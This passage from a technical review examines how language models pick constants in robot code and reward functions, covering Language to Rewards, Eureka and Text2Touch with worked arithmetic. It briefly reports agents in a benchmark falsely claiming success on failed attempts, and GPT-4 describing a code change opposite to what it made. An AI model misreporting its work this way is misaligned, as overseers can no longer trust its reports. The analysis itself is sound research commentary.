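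Wrong coordinates should appear mostly among the 280, but that group also includes motions the planner rejected and attempts in which the agent never requested a suitable target. The researchers state that their categories do not identify the cause, so we don't know how many of the failures came from wrong numbers.

### Constants that changed between attempts

Success rates hide individual numbers, but the printed programs and revision histories contain a few that can be followed.

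In one trial from Fu and colleagues, the robot had to take a stack of two cubes apart and rebuild it in the opposite order. The first program accepted whatever grasp point the grasp planner returned. The run printed these coordinates, in metres:

- Grasp point for the red cube: (0.042, 0.086, −0.043)
- Red cube: (0.687, 0.121, −0.092)

The grasp point was about 65 centimetres from the cube and 11 centimetres from the robot's own base. The model noticed this in the output, and its next program contained a new constant. In simplified form:

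```python
if distance_from_base(grasp) < 0.2:    # metres
    grasp = cube_position
```

The new test would have caught the bad grasp, but it would also pass a grasp point 40 centimetres from the base and 30 centimetres from the cube. A better test would compare the grasp point with the cube's position, which would catch both errors wherever the cube stood. The researchers point out that the model's test covers only the failure that had just occurred.

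*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a better revision method, which divides the work between two agents. A programming agent writes tools, such as a complete pick-and-place movement, and revises them between episodes. An execution agent looks at the scene, chooses a tool and supplies its arguments, including the pixel where the gripper should grasp.

The programming agent, Claude Fable 5.1, had a pick-and-place tool for rigid objects and had to make it fold a shirt. The first version rejected every click on the shirt because it took the shirt for a large rigid object. Seven revisions followed, with one of the authors steering in ordinary language. One revision changed the height at which the fingers let go of the cloth:

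- **Before:** the median of the layer heights
- **After:** the 0.9 quantile of the layer heights around the release point, which is the height that 90% of the readings do not exceed

Suppose 60% of the depth readings fall on a single layer of cloth 2 millimetres above the table, and 40% on a folded part at 6 millimetres. The median is 2 millimetres, so the fingers would release 4 millimetres below the top of the fold. The 0.9 quantile is 6 millimetres, so they would release level with the top. The agent had replaced the median with the 0.9 quantile, which adapts to thicker cloth without further tuning.

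Training can make a similar change. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on the results of its own robot programs in simulation. In one example from before this training, the model placed a cube a fixed 0.05 metres above the centre of another. This offset is right for two 5-centimetre cubes but 1 centimetre too low for two 6-centimetre cubes. After training, the model measured both cubes and added half the height of each.

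Success at stacking rose from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 12% to 76% on a real arm. Most of the improvement probably had little to do with the offset, because the earlier program also lacked a step for picking up the first cube.

A person's comment can also prompt the model to correct a number. When a real robot failed to pick up an apple, someone typed "grasped the apple too high", and the revised program succeeded on the next attempt. The comment gives a direction but no distance, so the model still had to choose the size of the correction, much as it does with "a bit to the right". Fu and colleagues don't report the grasp heights before and after the revision. A person who objected to the speed in the earlier example could get it corrected in the same way.

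### Constants that success leaves alone

Once the task succeeds, nothing prompts the agent to check the remaining numbers. In one program, a comment describes a safety margin of 1 centimetre, but the code adds 1.5 centimetres. The mismatch went uncorrected because a real arm running the program still stacked two cubes and a tennis ball.

Another printed program keeps only grasps that point steeply enough downwards. Its comment gives the limit as a downward tilt of at least 60 degrees, but the test accepts anything steeper than 30 degrees below the horizontal. The model treated an angle from the vertical as an angle from the table. An engineer who trusted the comment would misjudge which grasps the robot will try.

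The success check can also contain a guessed number. The 15-centimetre threshold for a lifted cube works in this program because the arm lifts by 25 centimetres. If the model had chosen a lift of 10 centimetres, the check would have reported a failure even with the cube firmly in the gripper, and the agent would have started revising a good grasp.

An agent can also stop too early. In CodeActionBench, the agent decides when it has finished, and a hidden program judges the result. Claude Opus 5, under the standard software, claimed success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 3 of 20. After such a claim the agent does no further rounds, so any wrong constant stays in the code.

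Telling the agent to check the output more strictly did not solve this, and it doesn't help if the output lacks the relevant measurement. When Fu and colleagues prompted CaP-Agent0 to assume nothing and look for explicit evidence that each step had worked, average success was 65.4%, compared with 68.3% without the prompt.

### Values that fit only one scene

A grasp height that works after three failed attempts on one mug may fit only that mug. This hardly matters within a single trial, because the robot has only that mug to pick up. It becomes a serious problem when the number stays in a program or library for later use.

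CaP-Agent0's library, which Gemini 3 Pro built from functions that recurred in successful programs, does keep numbers. By default, its function for choosing a grasp rejects any grasp tilted more than about 37 degrees from straight down (a cosine below 0.8). In the stacking program for the real arm, the model had added a fallback that allowed up to 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5) if no grasp passed. Both cosines look like round guesses. They worked often enough for the simulated cubes, but there is no evidence that they suit a bottle on a crowded shelf.

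CodeActionBench can't test the objection, because each task has one fixed scene. Success is unreliable even when the scene doesn't change. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but only 15 in all three attempts. Each attempt starts afresh, so the agent has to find its constants again.

Ge and colleagues took more precautions with the shirt. They required every version of the tool to pass tests and to contain no special case for a particular garment or scene, and they froze the last version before the evaluation. Four execution agents then folded the shirt in 3 of 20 episodes on the first five layouts and 2 of 20 on five others. The success rate fell only slightly on the second set, but it was already too low on the first for the comparison to show much.

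A human operator using the same tool and choosing the pixels succeeded in 4 of 5 episodes, so apparently the numbers inside the tool were good enough and the agents were choosing poor arguments for it. None of the other studies comes as close to locating a numeric fault. In most of the failed episodes with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the first pinch was at the very tip of the sleeve, and the fingers closed on nothing.

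The same study supports choosing arguments as late as possible. Over five tasks, agents that inspected the scene and wrote a complete program, which then ran without them, succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes. Agents that looked again after every tool call succeeded in 28 of 50. The interface also rejects pixels from images taken before the robot last moved, so the agent can't base a constant on an outdated pixel location. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing numbers later, since an agent that looks again can also change its plan.

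Only RLE-Bench accounts for this objection in its scoring. The agent develops its code in one environment, and the benchmark then runs the submitted code under conditions the agent has not seen. In one task, the agent writes a controller for an arm with a magnetic gripper that must move U-shaped metal parts from a bin to a conveyor belt. The score depends on how efficiently the arm works, so needlessly slow movement lowers it even if every part arrives.

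Another task is to build gravity compensation for a GELLO arm, a small arm that a person moves by hand to steer a larger robot. The agent designs the mechanism and writes its control software, and the benchmark tests both with unseen poses and loads. The forearm from the earlier torque example shows why a fixed torque would fail. It needed 5.9 newton-metres to stay level, but it needs 8.8 with a 0.5-kilogram load 0.6 metres from the elbow. A controller that always applied 5.9 newton-metres would appear to work in development but would let the loaded arm sink.

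Ma and colleagues found that no model made consistently sound decisions in the mechanical design tasks, which include this one, and that models struggled most when a choice had delayed or indirect physical effects. That fits the rest of the evidence, since a loop corrects a missed grasp within a round but gets no signal about a load it never tried. But their scores cover whole designs, so they don't show how often a badly chosen constant caused a failure. None of the four studies ran a more direct test, which would be to put the first draft's constants back into a program that finally worked and rerun it in both the original scene and new ones.

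## Reward targets chosen by the model, weights fixed by engineers

Engineers can give the model fewer constants to write instead of correcting bad ones after a run. In Language to Rewards, a 2023 system that combines a language model with a predictive controller, engineers wrote the reward terms in advance, and the model mostly fills in target values. Yu and colleagues explained in a blog post that year that ideally the model would write the whole reward function, but this was still difficult for models, and users would have had to understand the code to fix a mistake.

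The experiments used GPT-4, so the success rates are out of date, but newer systems still use the design. The paper includes its prompts and nearly all its weights, so for most of the numbers, readers can tell whether the model or the engineers chose them.

### From a command to a reward

GPT-4 processes each command in two passes. In the first, it fills in a template of sentences about how the robot should move, with blanks for the numbers. Each blank has a default value, such as a torso height of 0.3 metres or a turning speed of 0 degrees per second for the four-legged robot. The result is a plain-English description, which a user can read more easily than code.

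In the second pass, GPT-4 turns the description into function calls (and degrees into radians). For the command to stand on two back feet like a human, one of its programs was, in simplified form:

```python
set_torso_targets(height=0.65, pitch=deg2rad(90), roll=0,
                  location=(0, 0), heading=0)
set_foot_target("front_left",  height=0.65)
set_foot_target("front_right", height=0.65)
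set_foot_target("back_left",   height=0.0)
set_foot_target("back_right",  height=0.0)
```

The program contains no joint angles or motor commands. The predictive controller, or planner, finds those with the help of the MuJoCo physics simulator.

The planner maximises a reward of this form:

R(s, a) = −[ w₁ · n(r₁) + w₂ · n(r₂) + … + w_M · n(r_M) ]

Each r is a residual, the gap between a current value and its target. For torso height, r = h − h\*, where h is the current height and h\* is the 0.65 from the program. The norm n turns the gap into a penalty that is zero at the target and grows as the value moves above or below it. The term's weight is w. A robot that meets every target scores 0, and any error lowers the score.

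Yu and colleagues use the squared error as the norm, so each term subtracts w · r² from the reward. Unlike the exponential terms in the cup example, a squared term has no reward temperature, so there is one fewer number that could be set incorrectly.

### Who sets the weights

According to the paper's main text, the language model adjusts both the parameters and the weights. The researchers picked the weights, however, according to the appendix, so that the terms would have about the same magnitude. In that account, the model sets the targets and can switch a term off by giving it a weight of zero.

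The prompts support the appendix, because none of the functions that GPT-4 may call takes a weight as an argument, and a rule forbids it from inventing new ones. The two accounts are consistent if "adjusting the weights" only means switching terms on and off.

| Choice | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of each term | Engineers | Squared gap between actual and target height |
| Default weights | Engineers | Height 1.0, pitch 0.6, turning speed 0.1 |
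| Which optional terms count | Model | Whether a front paw has a target height |
| Target values | Model, guided by numbers in the prompt | Torso at 0.65 m |
| Length of the motion | Model, with a default of 2 seconds | 4 seconds |

The model has to include some terms even when it has no information about them. Each call that sets the torso's targets must include a height, a pitch and a roll, so GPT-4 has to supply a height even when the user types only "Spin fast".

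### Numbers the prompt supplies

The engineers also influence the targets, because the prompts contain measurements of the robot. The standing height of 0.3 metres appears as the template's default, in the rules below the template, and in the description of the torso function. The rules also give a torso height of about 0.65 metres for when the robot stands upright on two feet.

The appendix prints three sample programs from the full system for standing on two feet. All three set both the torso and the front paws to 0.65 metres, although the prompt gives no paw height for this pose. The program in the paper's diagrams uses 0.7 for both. The two programs printed from a test without the first pass put the torso at 0.6 and the front paws at 0.3. These programs are too few to prove copying, but reusing a nearby number for a different quantity looks a lot like what Codex did with its displacements.

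After watching the simulated robot, a user told the system to leave the height of the front paws to the controller, and GPT-4 dropped both height targets. The user then asked for a moonwalk, and GPT-4 chose a backward speed of 0.2 metres per second. It changed this to 0.5 when the user asked for that speed.

Other targets have even less justification. In an example on Yu and colleagues' project website, the program for "Sit like a dog" sets the torso height to 0.15 metres, half the standing height, and the pitch to 45 degrees. For a command to head towards the sunset, the program makes the robot walk at 0.5 metres per second, though the user didn't mention a speed.

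The prompts encourage this sort of guess. They include instructions for GPT-4 to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value, and to assume that the robot "is capable of doing anything, even for the most challenging task". The second prompt also requires it to guess the positions of objects rather than calculate them. These rules presumably keep the model from refusing a command or leaving a blank. But the prompts give no top speed for walking or turning, so they don't limit the speeds the model can choose.

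### When a target acts like a weight

With the default weights, height has a weight of 1.0 and turning speed a weight of 0.1. Height might therefore seem ten times as important. But the errors are in different units, and the reward squares them:

- A turning speed 1 radian per second off target costs 0.1 × 1² = 0.1.
- A torso 0.1 metres off target costs 1.0 × 0.1² = 0.01.

A torso 0.3 metres too low, which puts this robot flat on the floor, adds a penalty of only 0.09. If torso height and turning speed were the only two terms, the robot would get a higher reward by lying on its belly to correct a turning-speed error of 1 radian per second.

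The researchers chose the weights so that a height error of 0.3 metres and a turning error of 1 radian per second would incur about the same penalty. That balance holds only for errors of roughly that size, and the size of the error depends on the target the model picks. If the target is 7 radians per second faster than the robot can turn, the turning penalty is 0.1 × 7² = 4.9, more than fifty times the penalty for a collapsed torso.

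Suppose that the robot can turn at 3 radians per second with its torso at the normal 0.3 metres, and that every 10 centimetres of crouching lets it turn 0.2 radians per second faster. (These two figures are invented.) Let g be the amount by which the target exceeds 3 radians per second, and d the drop of the torso in metres. The total cost is

C(d) = 0.1 · (g − 2d)² + 1.0 · d²

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = g/7, so each radian per second of excess target lowers the torso by about 14 centimetres.

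| Target turning speed (rad/s) | Torso height with the lowest cost (m) | Speed reached (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.23 | 3.14 |
| 4.0 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | 3.57 |

In the last row, the robot would in practice stop where its belly met the floor. It would have given up its posture to gain at most 0.57 radians per second, and it would still be far from the target.

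This happens because the benefit of reducing a squared error grows with the error. Turning slightly faster lowers the weighted squared error at a rate of 2 × 0.1 × (remaining gap), so doubling the gap has the same immediate effect on the planner as doubling the weight. A model with no access to the weights can therefore still upset the balance between the terms by choosing an unreachable target. With a target of 3 or less, both errors can be zero at once, so the weights don't affect the final pose.

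This failure was calculated, not observed. The real reward also has terms for pitch, roll and the feet, which might keep the robot upright for longer. But "Spin fast" was one of the evaluation tasks, and GPT-4 had to choose a number for "fast" without knowing the robot's top speed.

### What the 90% figure counts

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a many-jointed hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten programs, and the planner ran each program 50 times. The system reliably solved about 90% of the tasks. The baseline, *Code as Policies* with a small set of primitives, solved about 50%.

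Some of that gap comes from the choice of primitives. The baseline did well when a primitive matched the task, as in touching an object, or when the prompt had a close example, as in sitting down. To make the robot stand on two feet, it had to write three joint angles for each leg. One printed attempt gives the front legs the angles 0, 1 and 1.5, the same angles the prompt lists for standing on all fours. A torso height and a pitch are much easier to guess than twelve joint angles, which probably explains part of the advantage of rewards.

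The score is weak evidence of whether the targets were good, because most of the success criteria are loose or don't involve the number the model had to choose. "Lift paw higher" requires only that the paw end up higher than before. "Spin fast" requires a fast turning speed, but the list of tasks doesn't define "fast". In the lifting task, the user specifies a height of 0.5 metres, and the object has to stay above 0.4 metres for one second. For the sunset command, the expected behaviour is facing west, so a walking speed of 0.2 or 1.0 would presumably have done as well as 0.5.

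The failures also can't be attributed to the numbers alone. With the right reward, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks, so the failures on those tasks came mainly from the reward. But a reward can be wrong because it lacks a term. Without the first pass, GPT-4 often left out the term that rewards the hand for approaching the drawer handle, an error that no choice of target would have fixed.

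One experiment comes close to testing the anchors. The researchers deleted nearly all the rules from the prompts, and performance fell. The deleted rules included the 0.65-metre figure, the instructions on best judgement and the explanation of how to time the steps, while the 0.3-metre figure stayed in the template and the function description. The paper doesn't include a direct test that changes only the heights in the prompt and records the targets, or one that keeps the targets and varies the weights.

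### A speed penalty for the real robot

None of the reward terms for the arm in simulation concerns speed, so the planner was free to choose it. In simulation it sometimes found fast, dexterous manoeuvres that real hardware could not perform. Before running the system on a real arm, the researchers added another term by hand, with these parts:

- three times the gripper's speed, whenever that speed exceeds 0.3
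- the speed of the joints, whenever it exceeds 0.7
- 0.05 times the speed of the object
- 0.1 times the difference between the gripper's and the object's speeds, when the two are within 0.1 of each other
- 0.4 times an error in the gripper's opening, which should be wide far from the object and closed near it

The paper gives no units, but they are presumably metres, radians and seconds. The first part is zero up to a speed of 0.3 and jumps to 0.9 just above it, which should discourage the planner from exceeding that speed. Because this is only a penalty, the planner can still go above 0.3 if doing so improves the other terms enough.

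For "Lift the apple", the model's program brings the gripper to the apple, sets a target height of 0.5 metres that the user didn't specify, and calls the penalty function. That function takes no arguments, so the model can switch the penalty on but can't change its numbers. The arm picked up an apple in 7 of 10 attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in 7, and opened a drawer in 8. The results include no comparison without the penalty, so we don't know how much it contributed.

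### Later systems

*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar recent system. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, picks terms from a fixed library and sets their targets, and a predictive controller finds the motion. The model can also divide a task into stages with different terms, which Language to Rewards could not do. In one stage, for example, it sets the target for the centre of an eraser 0.0465 metres above a box. The model receives the positions of all objects, so it probably calculated such an exact number from the geometry.

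Two changes address the problem of the spinning robot. First, the reward divides each residual by a scale in the residual's own units, so metres and radians become comparable. Second, the cost of an error during the motion is

c = √(1 + (r/s)²) − 1

where s is the scale. This is roughly quadratic for small errors and roughly linear for large ones. When an error grows from 1 scale to 7, the pull on the planner rises by about 40%, whereas with a squared error it would rise sevenfold. An unreachable target therefore does much less damage. (The costs at the end of each planned stretch are still squared, so the protection is incomplete.)

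Penalties on joint speed, large contact forces and jerky control apply in every stage, whatever the model writes. But it is again unclear who sets the weights. Lu and colleagues define the weights as part of the program, yet they ask the model to output only term names and their input parameters.

They also reran Language to Rewards with GPT-5.6 on four table-top tasks, such as pushing a box with an eraser, and it succeeded in 11 of 40 trials. Their own system succeeded in 20 of 40 when the model wrote the program once, and in 36 of 40 when the model also reviewed its draft and got up to two rounds of feedback from simulation. The older set of terms has none for keeping hold of an object or for touching one object with another, and a much better language model evidently did not make up for that.

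Without the fixed library, single-draft successes fell from 20 of 40 to 8 of 40. This is good evidence that ready-made terms help, even with a 2026 model. It doesn't show that engineers choose better weights, because the library supplies the formulas as well as the weights.

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) used the same planner but had the model write the weights in its code. Both calls in the prompt's short example have a weight of 1.0, which gives the model another number to copy.

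*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model rates each term with an integer, and the program divides the integers by their mean and multiplies the results by a constant that an expert chose. Ratings of 2, 4 and 6 become factors of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and so do ratings of 20, 40 and 60. The model therefore controls the relative importance of the terms but can't increase all their weights together.

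In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), the model can edit only the weights, gains and speed bounds on a fixed list. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) uses the model's numbers as a first guess, which people then refine by stating which behaviour they prefer.

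*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) goes further and has the model choose no numbers. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the structure of the reward, and recordings of expert motion determine its parameters, though so far only in simulation. *CoRAL* (2026) instead has the model write the entire cost function, including its weights. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, an adapted version of CoRAL succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, well ahead of Language to Rewards, but it called the language model about once a second while the robot worked.

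## Weights, temperatures and bonuses in freely written reward code

In Language to Rewards, engineers wrote the formulas and chose the weights. A model that writes the whole reward function has to supply both, as well as the reward temperatures, the thresholds and any bonus for success. Nobody has balanced the terms beforehand, and one draft can easily contain ten guessed constants.

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail a system in which a language model writes reward code. The system ran on GPT-4, so its success rates are out of date, but the appendix includes the prompts, several complete reward functions and the training records that GPT-4 read between drafts. Text2Reward is another such system from about the same time. Jena and colleagues group the two systems together and list simulation as the test setting for both.

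### Sixteen drafts, five rounds

GPT-4 starts with a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that computes what the robot can observe. It doesn't see the reward that human experts wrote for the task. The search then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one that runs.
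3. A fitness function scores each policy, for example by how fast the humanoid runs.
4. A program takes the best reward function and lists, as text, the value of every reward term and of the fitness function at about ten points during training.
5. GPT-4 reads this summary together with the winning code and writes 16 new versions.

Five rounds require up to 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task. The prompt keeps only the latest winner and its summary, so it has no record of which constants were tried two rounds earlier, and GPT-4 may generate them again.

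### Raising a temperature from 20 to 30

The paper's example of a revised reward is for a five-fingered robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, the finished version is:

```python
rotation_error  = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
rotation_reward = exp(-30.0 * rotation_error)       # first draft: 20.0
distance_reward = exp(-10.0 * fingertip_distance)   # first draft: the distance itself
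excess          = spin_speed - 0.5
speed_penalty   = exp(-5.0 * excess) if excess > 0 else 0.0
total = 0.5 * rotation_reward + 0.3 * distance_reward - 0.2 * speed_penalty
```

This short function contains three temperatures, a speed threshold and three weights. (The first draft added the distance itself to the reward, which paid the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object.)

GPT-4 multiplies the error by the temperature here, whereas the cup example divided by it. A value of 20 in this code does the same as a reward temperature of 0.05 in the cup example, and raising it makes the score fall faster. The following figures come from arithmetic on the printed code, and the paper does not give them:

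| Rotation error in the code | Angle from the target | Reward with 20 | Reward with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0076 | 20° | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 74° | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 180° | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 |

(The angles assume that both orientations use the same sign convention.)

A learning algorithm needs the reward to change when the behaviour improves. If the object is 180 degrees from its target orientation and the hand turns it 10 degrees closer, the reward rises by 0.00006 with a temperature of 20 and by less than a millionth with 30. If the object is 20 degrees away, the same turn adds 0.10 with 20 and 0.15 with 30. Changing the temperature from 20 to 30 therefore strengthens the signal within about 46 degrees of the target and weakens it farther away.

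Most attempts start well outside that range. A random target orientation is on average about 126 degrees away, where the term is worth 0.004 with 20 and 0.0003 with 30. Learning can still succeed despite this weak signal at the start. In one printed search, the first winning reward consisted only of this term with a value of 20, and the hand trained with it reached a score of 9.29 successes in a row. Some of the many simulated hands probably brought the object close to its target by chance, and the algorithm could learn from those.

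### A speed penalty that works backwards

The third term is meant to discourage spinning faster than 0.5, but it is an exponential with a negative exponent, so it shrinks as the excess speed grows. Its constants look reasonable, with the penalty starting at 0.5, a temperature of 5 and a weight of 0.2. The table compares GPT-4's term with a version that uses the same constants in the form 0.2 × (1 − exp(−5 × excess)). Both columns are again calculated from the code.

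| Spin speed (rad/s) | Penalty as written | Penalty in the corrected form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| 3.0 | 0.0000007 | 0.200 |

The penalty as written is largest just above the threshold and almost vanishes at high speed. A hand that spins the object at 0.6 radians per second could avoid most of the penalty by slowing down slightly or spinning much faster. The fault is in the formula, so no positive temperature can fix it, and an engineer who checked only whether 0.5, 5 and 0.2 were plausible would miss it.

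Ma and colleagues printed unmodified output that uses the same formula with a threshold of 5, a temperature of 10 and a weight of 1. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, about three times the average rotation reward in the previous round, but falls below 0.01 by 5.5 radians per second. The task score nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43 in the round that introduced the penalty.

That rise is poor evidence that the penalty helped. Each candidate had only one training run during the search, and the winner was the best of up to 16, so chance could account for some of the gain. The fitness function counts successful rotations, not spin speed, so the search can keep a backwards speed term as long as it does little harm to the success count.

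### Size and pull

Multiplying every reward term by 100 leaves the best behaviour unchanged, although it can affect how smoothly an algorithm learns. The balance between the terms matters much more. In one draft for the running humanoid, GPT-4 rewarded speed with exp(speed / 1.0) and upright posture with exp(torso height / 1.0). Each additional metre per second therefore multiplied the speed term by 2.7. By the end of training, the speed term averaged 204 and the posture term 3.3.

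Given these values in the summary, GPT-4 raised the speed temperature to 5 and the posture temperature to 10. This code divides by the temperature, so a higher value flattens the curve. At the same speed and height, the terms would be about 2.9 and 1.1, which looks much better balanced.

Similar sizes don't guarantee a similar influence on behaviour, however. Influence depends on how much a term changes when the robot does something different:

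| Change in behaviour | Effect on the reward before | Effect on the reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 m/s faster | +351 | +0.64 |
| Lower the torso by 30 cm | −0.85 | −0.03 |

These values are approximate because they treat the averages as if they came from one robot. The revision made posture about twenty times more important relative to speed. But the robot could still lower its torso by 30 centimetres without losing reward if doing so made it just 0.06 metres per second faster. The posture term stays at about 1.1 whatever the robot does with its torso, so most of it is effectively a constant reward for each step.

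The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37 after this revision. GPT-4 had also added a penalty for energy use, so the new temperatures may not have caused the increase.

### A bonus against many small payments

Many reward functions give a bonus when the robot completes the task. The robot receives the other terms at every step, so the bonus has to be large enough to matter next to their sum over time.

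In the earlier cup example, with only the place term exp(−error / 0.05) and a weight of 1, an arm that holds the cup 1 centimetre from its goal earns 0.82 per step. Suppose putting the cup down ends the attempt and earns a bonus of 50. With 400 steps left, the arm can earn 328 by hovering, so it never puts the cup down.

Learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, which reduces the problem. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, those 400 steps are worth about 80, so a bonus of 50 is still too small but a bonus of 100, which would not be enough without the discount, now is. The right bonus therefore depends on the discount, the length of an attempt and the other terms. Eureka's first prompt includes only the observation code, so GPT-4 has to choose the bonus without seeing the discount.

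Human experts make this mistake too. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot must hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other and bring the spout to the bucket. The human-written reward subtracts the distances between the fingers and the handles. Once both hands are close enough (a summed finger distance below 0.7), it adds another term:

0.5 − 2d

where d is the distance in metres from the spout to the bucket's handle. If d is more than 0.25, this term is negative, so the robot loses reward at the moment its second hand comes within range. With d = 0.5, the loss is 0.5.

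The training record fits this explanation. The right hand settled at a summed distance of about 0.4, while the left mostly stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, just out of range. GPT-4 replaced the term with 5 × (1 − 2d), which is negative only when d is above 0.5, and flattened the penalties for finger distance. At d = 0.5, the second hand can now come within range without lowering the reward. Ma and colleagues report success rates of 11% for the human reward and 91% for the revised one. GPT-4's explanation mentions only that the term was small and that success was near zero, so GPT-4 may have reduced the problem without identifying it.

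### Letting the model scale the bonus

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale of the bonus directly. It applied Eureka's search to a harder task, in which a four-fingered hand with touch sensors rotates an object without dropping it. Each time the object reaches a sub-goal, the target moves, and the reward term for alignment with the target immediately drops. A robot could therefore get more reward by stopping just short of the sub-goal, unless the bonus makes up for the loss.

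By their account, Eureka adds a fixed bonus B to whatever reward the model writes:

total = R + B

The size of R varies widely between drafts, so the same B can be overwhelming in one and negligible in another. Field and colleagues instead passed B and a penalty P for ending an attempt early as inputs to the model's function, and the model could multiply each by a factor of its choice. They also tried listing all 70-plus available variables in the prompt, because models often mixed up their names and types.

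They tested five models with each combination and generated 100 reward functions per combination. They then retrained the best reward from each set at length. The table gives the highest number of full rotations per attempt:

| Model | Original prompt | Variable list only | Scalable bonus and penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5.38 |
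| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.42 | 5.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.26 | 5.08 |

None of the five models succeeded without a scalable bonus and penalty. Two needed only this change, and the other three also needed the variable list. The experiment changed the bonus and penalty together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

The five best reward functions multiply the bonus by anything from 5 to 50. That looks like wide disagreement, but the other terms differ in size too. The next table compares each multiplier with the most that the other positive terms can add in one step, calculated from the printed functions:

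| Model | Bonus multiplier | Maximum of the other terms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

The multipliers span a factor of ten, but the ratios span less than a factor of three. An o3-mini multiplier of 50 and a Llama multiplier of 5 are nearly the same choice. For the same reason, copying a good-looking bonus from one reward function into another is risky.

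The penalty's weight seems to need less precision. GPT-4o and o3-mini left the penalty at full size, while Gemini multiplied it by 0.001, with a comment about keeping it from dominating. The best Llama and DeepSeek functions omitted it.

Field and colleagues also trained policies for a real robot hand that used only touch and joint sensors. Across all objects and hand positions, the three policies based on model-written rewards averaged 1.18 to 1.37 rotations, compared with 0.99 for the one based on a human-written reward.

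### Advice on scale in the prompt

Eureka's prompts tell GPT-4 how to adjust reward terms but give it no target values or weights. If one term is much larger than the others, the instruction is "you must re-scale its value to a proper range". If a term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should consider "changing its scale or the value of its temperature parameter", rewriting the term or deleting it. Each transformed term needs its own temperature, which "must be a named variable in the reward function".

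Named constants are easier to find and revise, provided that the code uses them. In the hand example with the score of 9.29, GPT-4 wrote:

```python
rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
rotation_temp = 20.0
```

The second line has no effect. Someone who changed `rotation_temp` to 30 would get the same reward and might conclude that the temperature doesn't matter. GPT-4 kept the unused variable in the next round.

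The prompt also doesn't specify whether a temperature should multiply or divide, and GPT-4 did both. "Increase the temperature" therefore sharpens the reward in one program and flattens it in another. GPT-4 seems to have lost track of the direction itself in a task where two hands throw and catch an object. The human reward is equivalent to

exp(−10 × distance) × exp(−0.2 × rotation error)

The summary showed that the rotation error stayed at about 2.2 radians. GPT-4 announced that it would "try to make it more sensitive to the changes in rotation" and leave the distance part alone. Its code was equivalent to

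exp(−12.5 × distance) × exp(−0.1 × rotation error)

This halves the sensitivity to rotation and increases the sensitivity to distance, the opposite of what GPT-4 said it had done. Success still rose from 33% to 64%, so the score gave no sign of the mistake. The fitness function for this task checks only whether the object is within 0.03 of its target position, so reducing the sensitivity to rotation may well have been the right change.

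### What the training summary leaves out

The summary can show whether the constants suit the task. In Text2Touch, it showed that the position term had stayed between 0.37 and 0.70, so o3-mini lowered the temperature to separate small errors more clearly. The summary gave the size of the errors in this task, which o3-mini could only guess when it wrote the first draft.

DeepSeek-R1 made a prediction that the next summary could check. It revised a term for the object's alignment and expected its average to rise from 0.01 to between 0.3 and 0.5. The new average was 0.51. (DeepSeek-R1 called this a five- to eightfold increase, although it is at least thirtyfold.)

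But the summary contains only the values that the model's code reports. In that same DeepSeek-R1 function, a term called `velocity_penalty` adds as much as 0.5 to the reward when the object moves slowly. The code reports this term with a minus sign, so the summary listed about −0.49 throughout training, which looks like a steady penalty, while the robot was receiving a reward of 0.49. Other functions report their terms before applying the weights, as in the hand example above. A model that compares those terms has to multiply them by the weights itself.

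A flat value can also have several causes. In GPT-4o's best function for Text2Touch, the orientation term is

0.3 × exp(−3 × length of the rotation quaternion)

A quaternion describes a rotation with four numbers, and its length is 1 for any valid rotation, so the term is about 0.015 whatever the object's orientation. According to a code comment, GPT-4o had "further increased" the temperature to 3. Changing the temperature could not make the term depend on orientation, but the reward still produced 5.46 rotations because other terms and the bonus provided enough guidance.

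A reward term can stay flat and still work. In Eureka's hand example, the rotation reward stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first checkpoint, while the number of successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Each success brings a new target, so the average error can stay the same while the hand gets faster. A model that followed the advice on flat terms too literally might have replaced the only term that was working.

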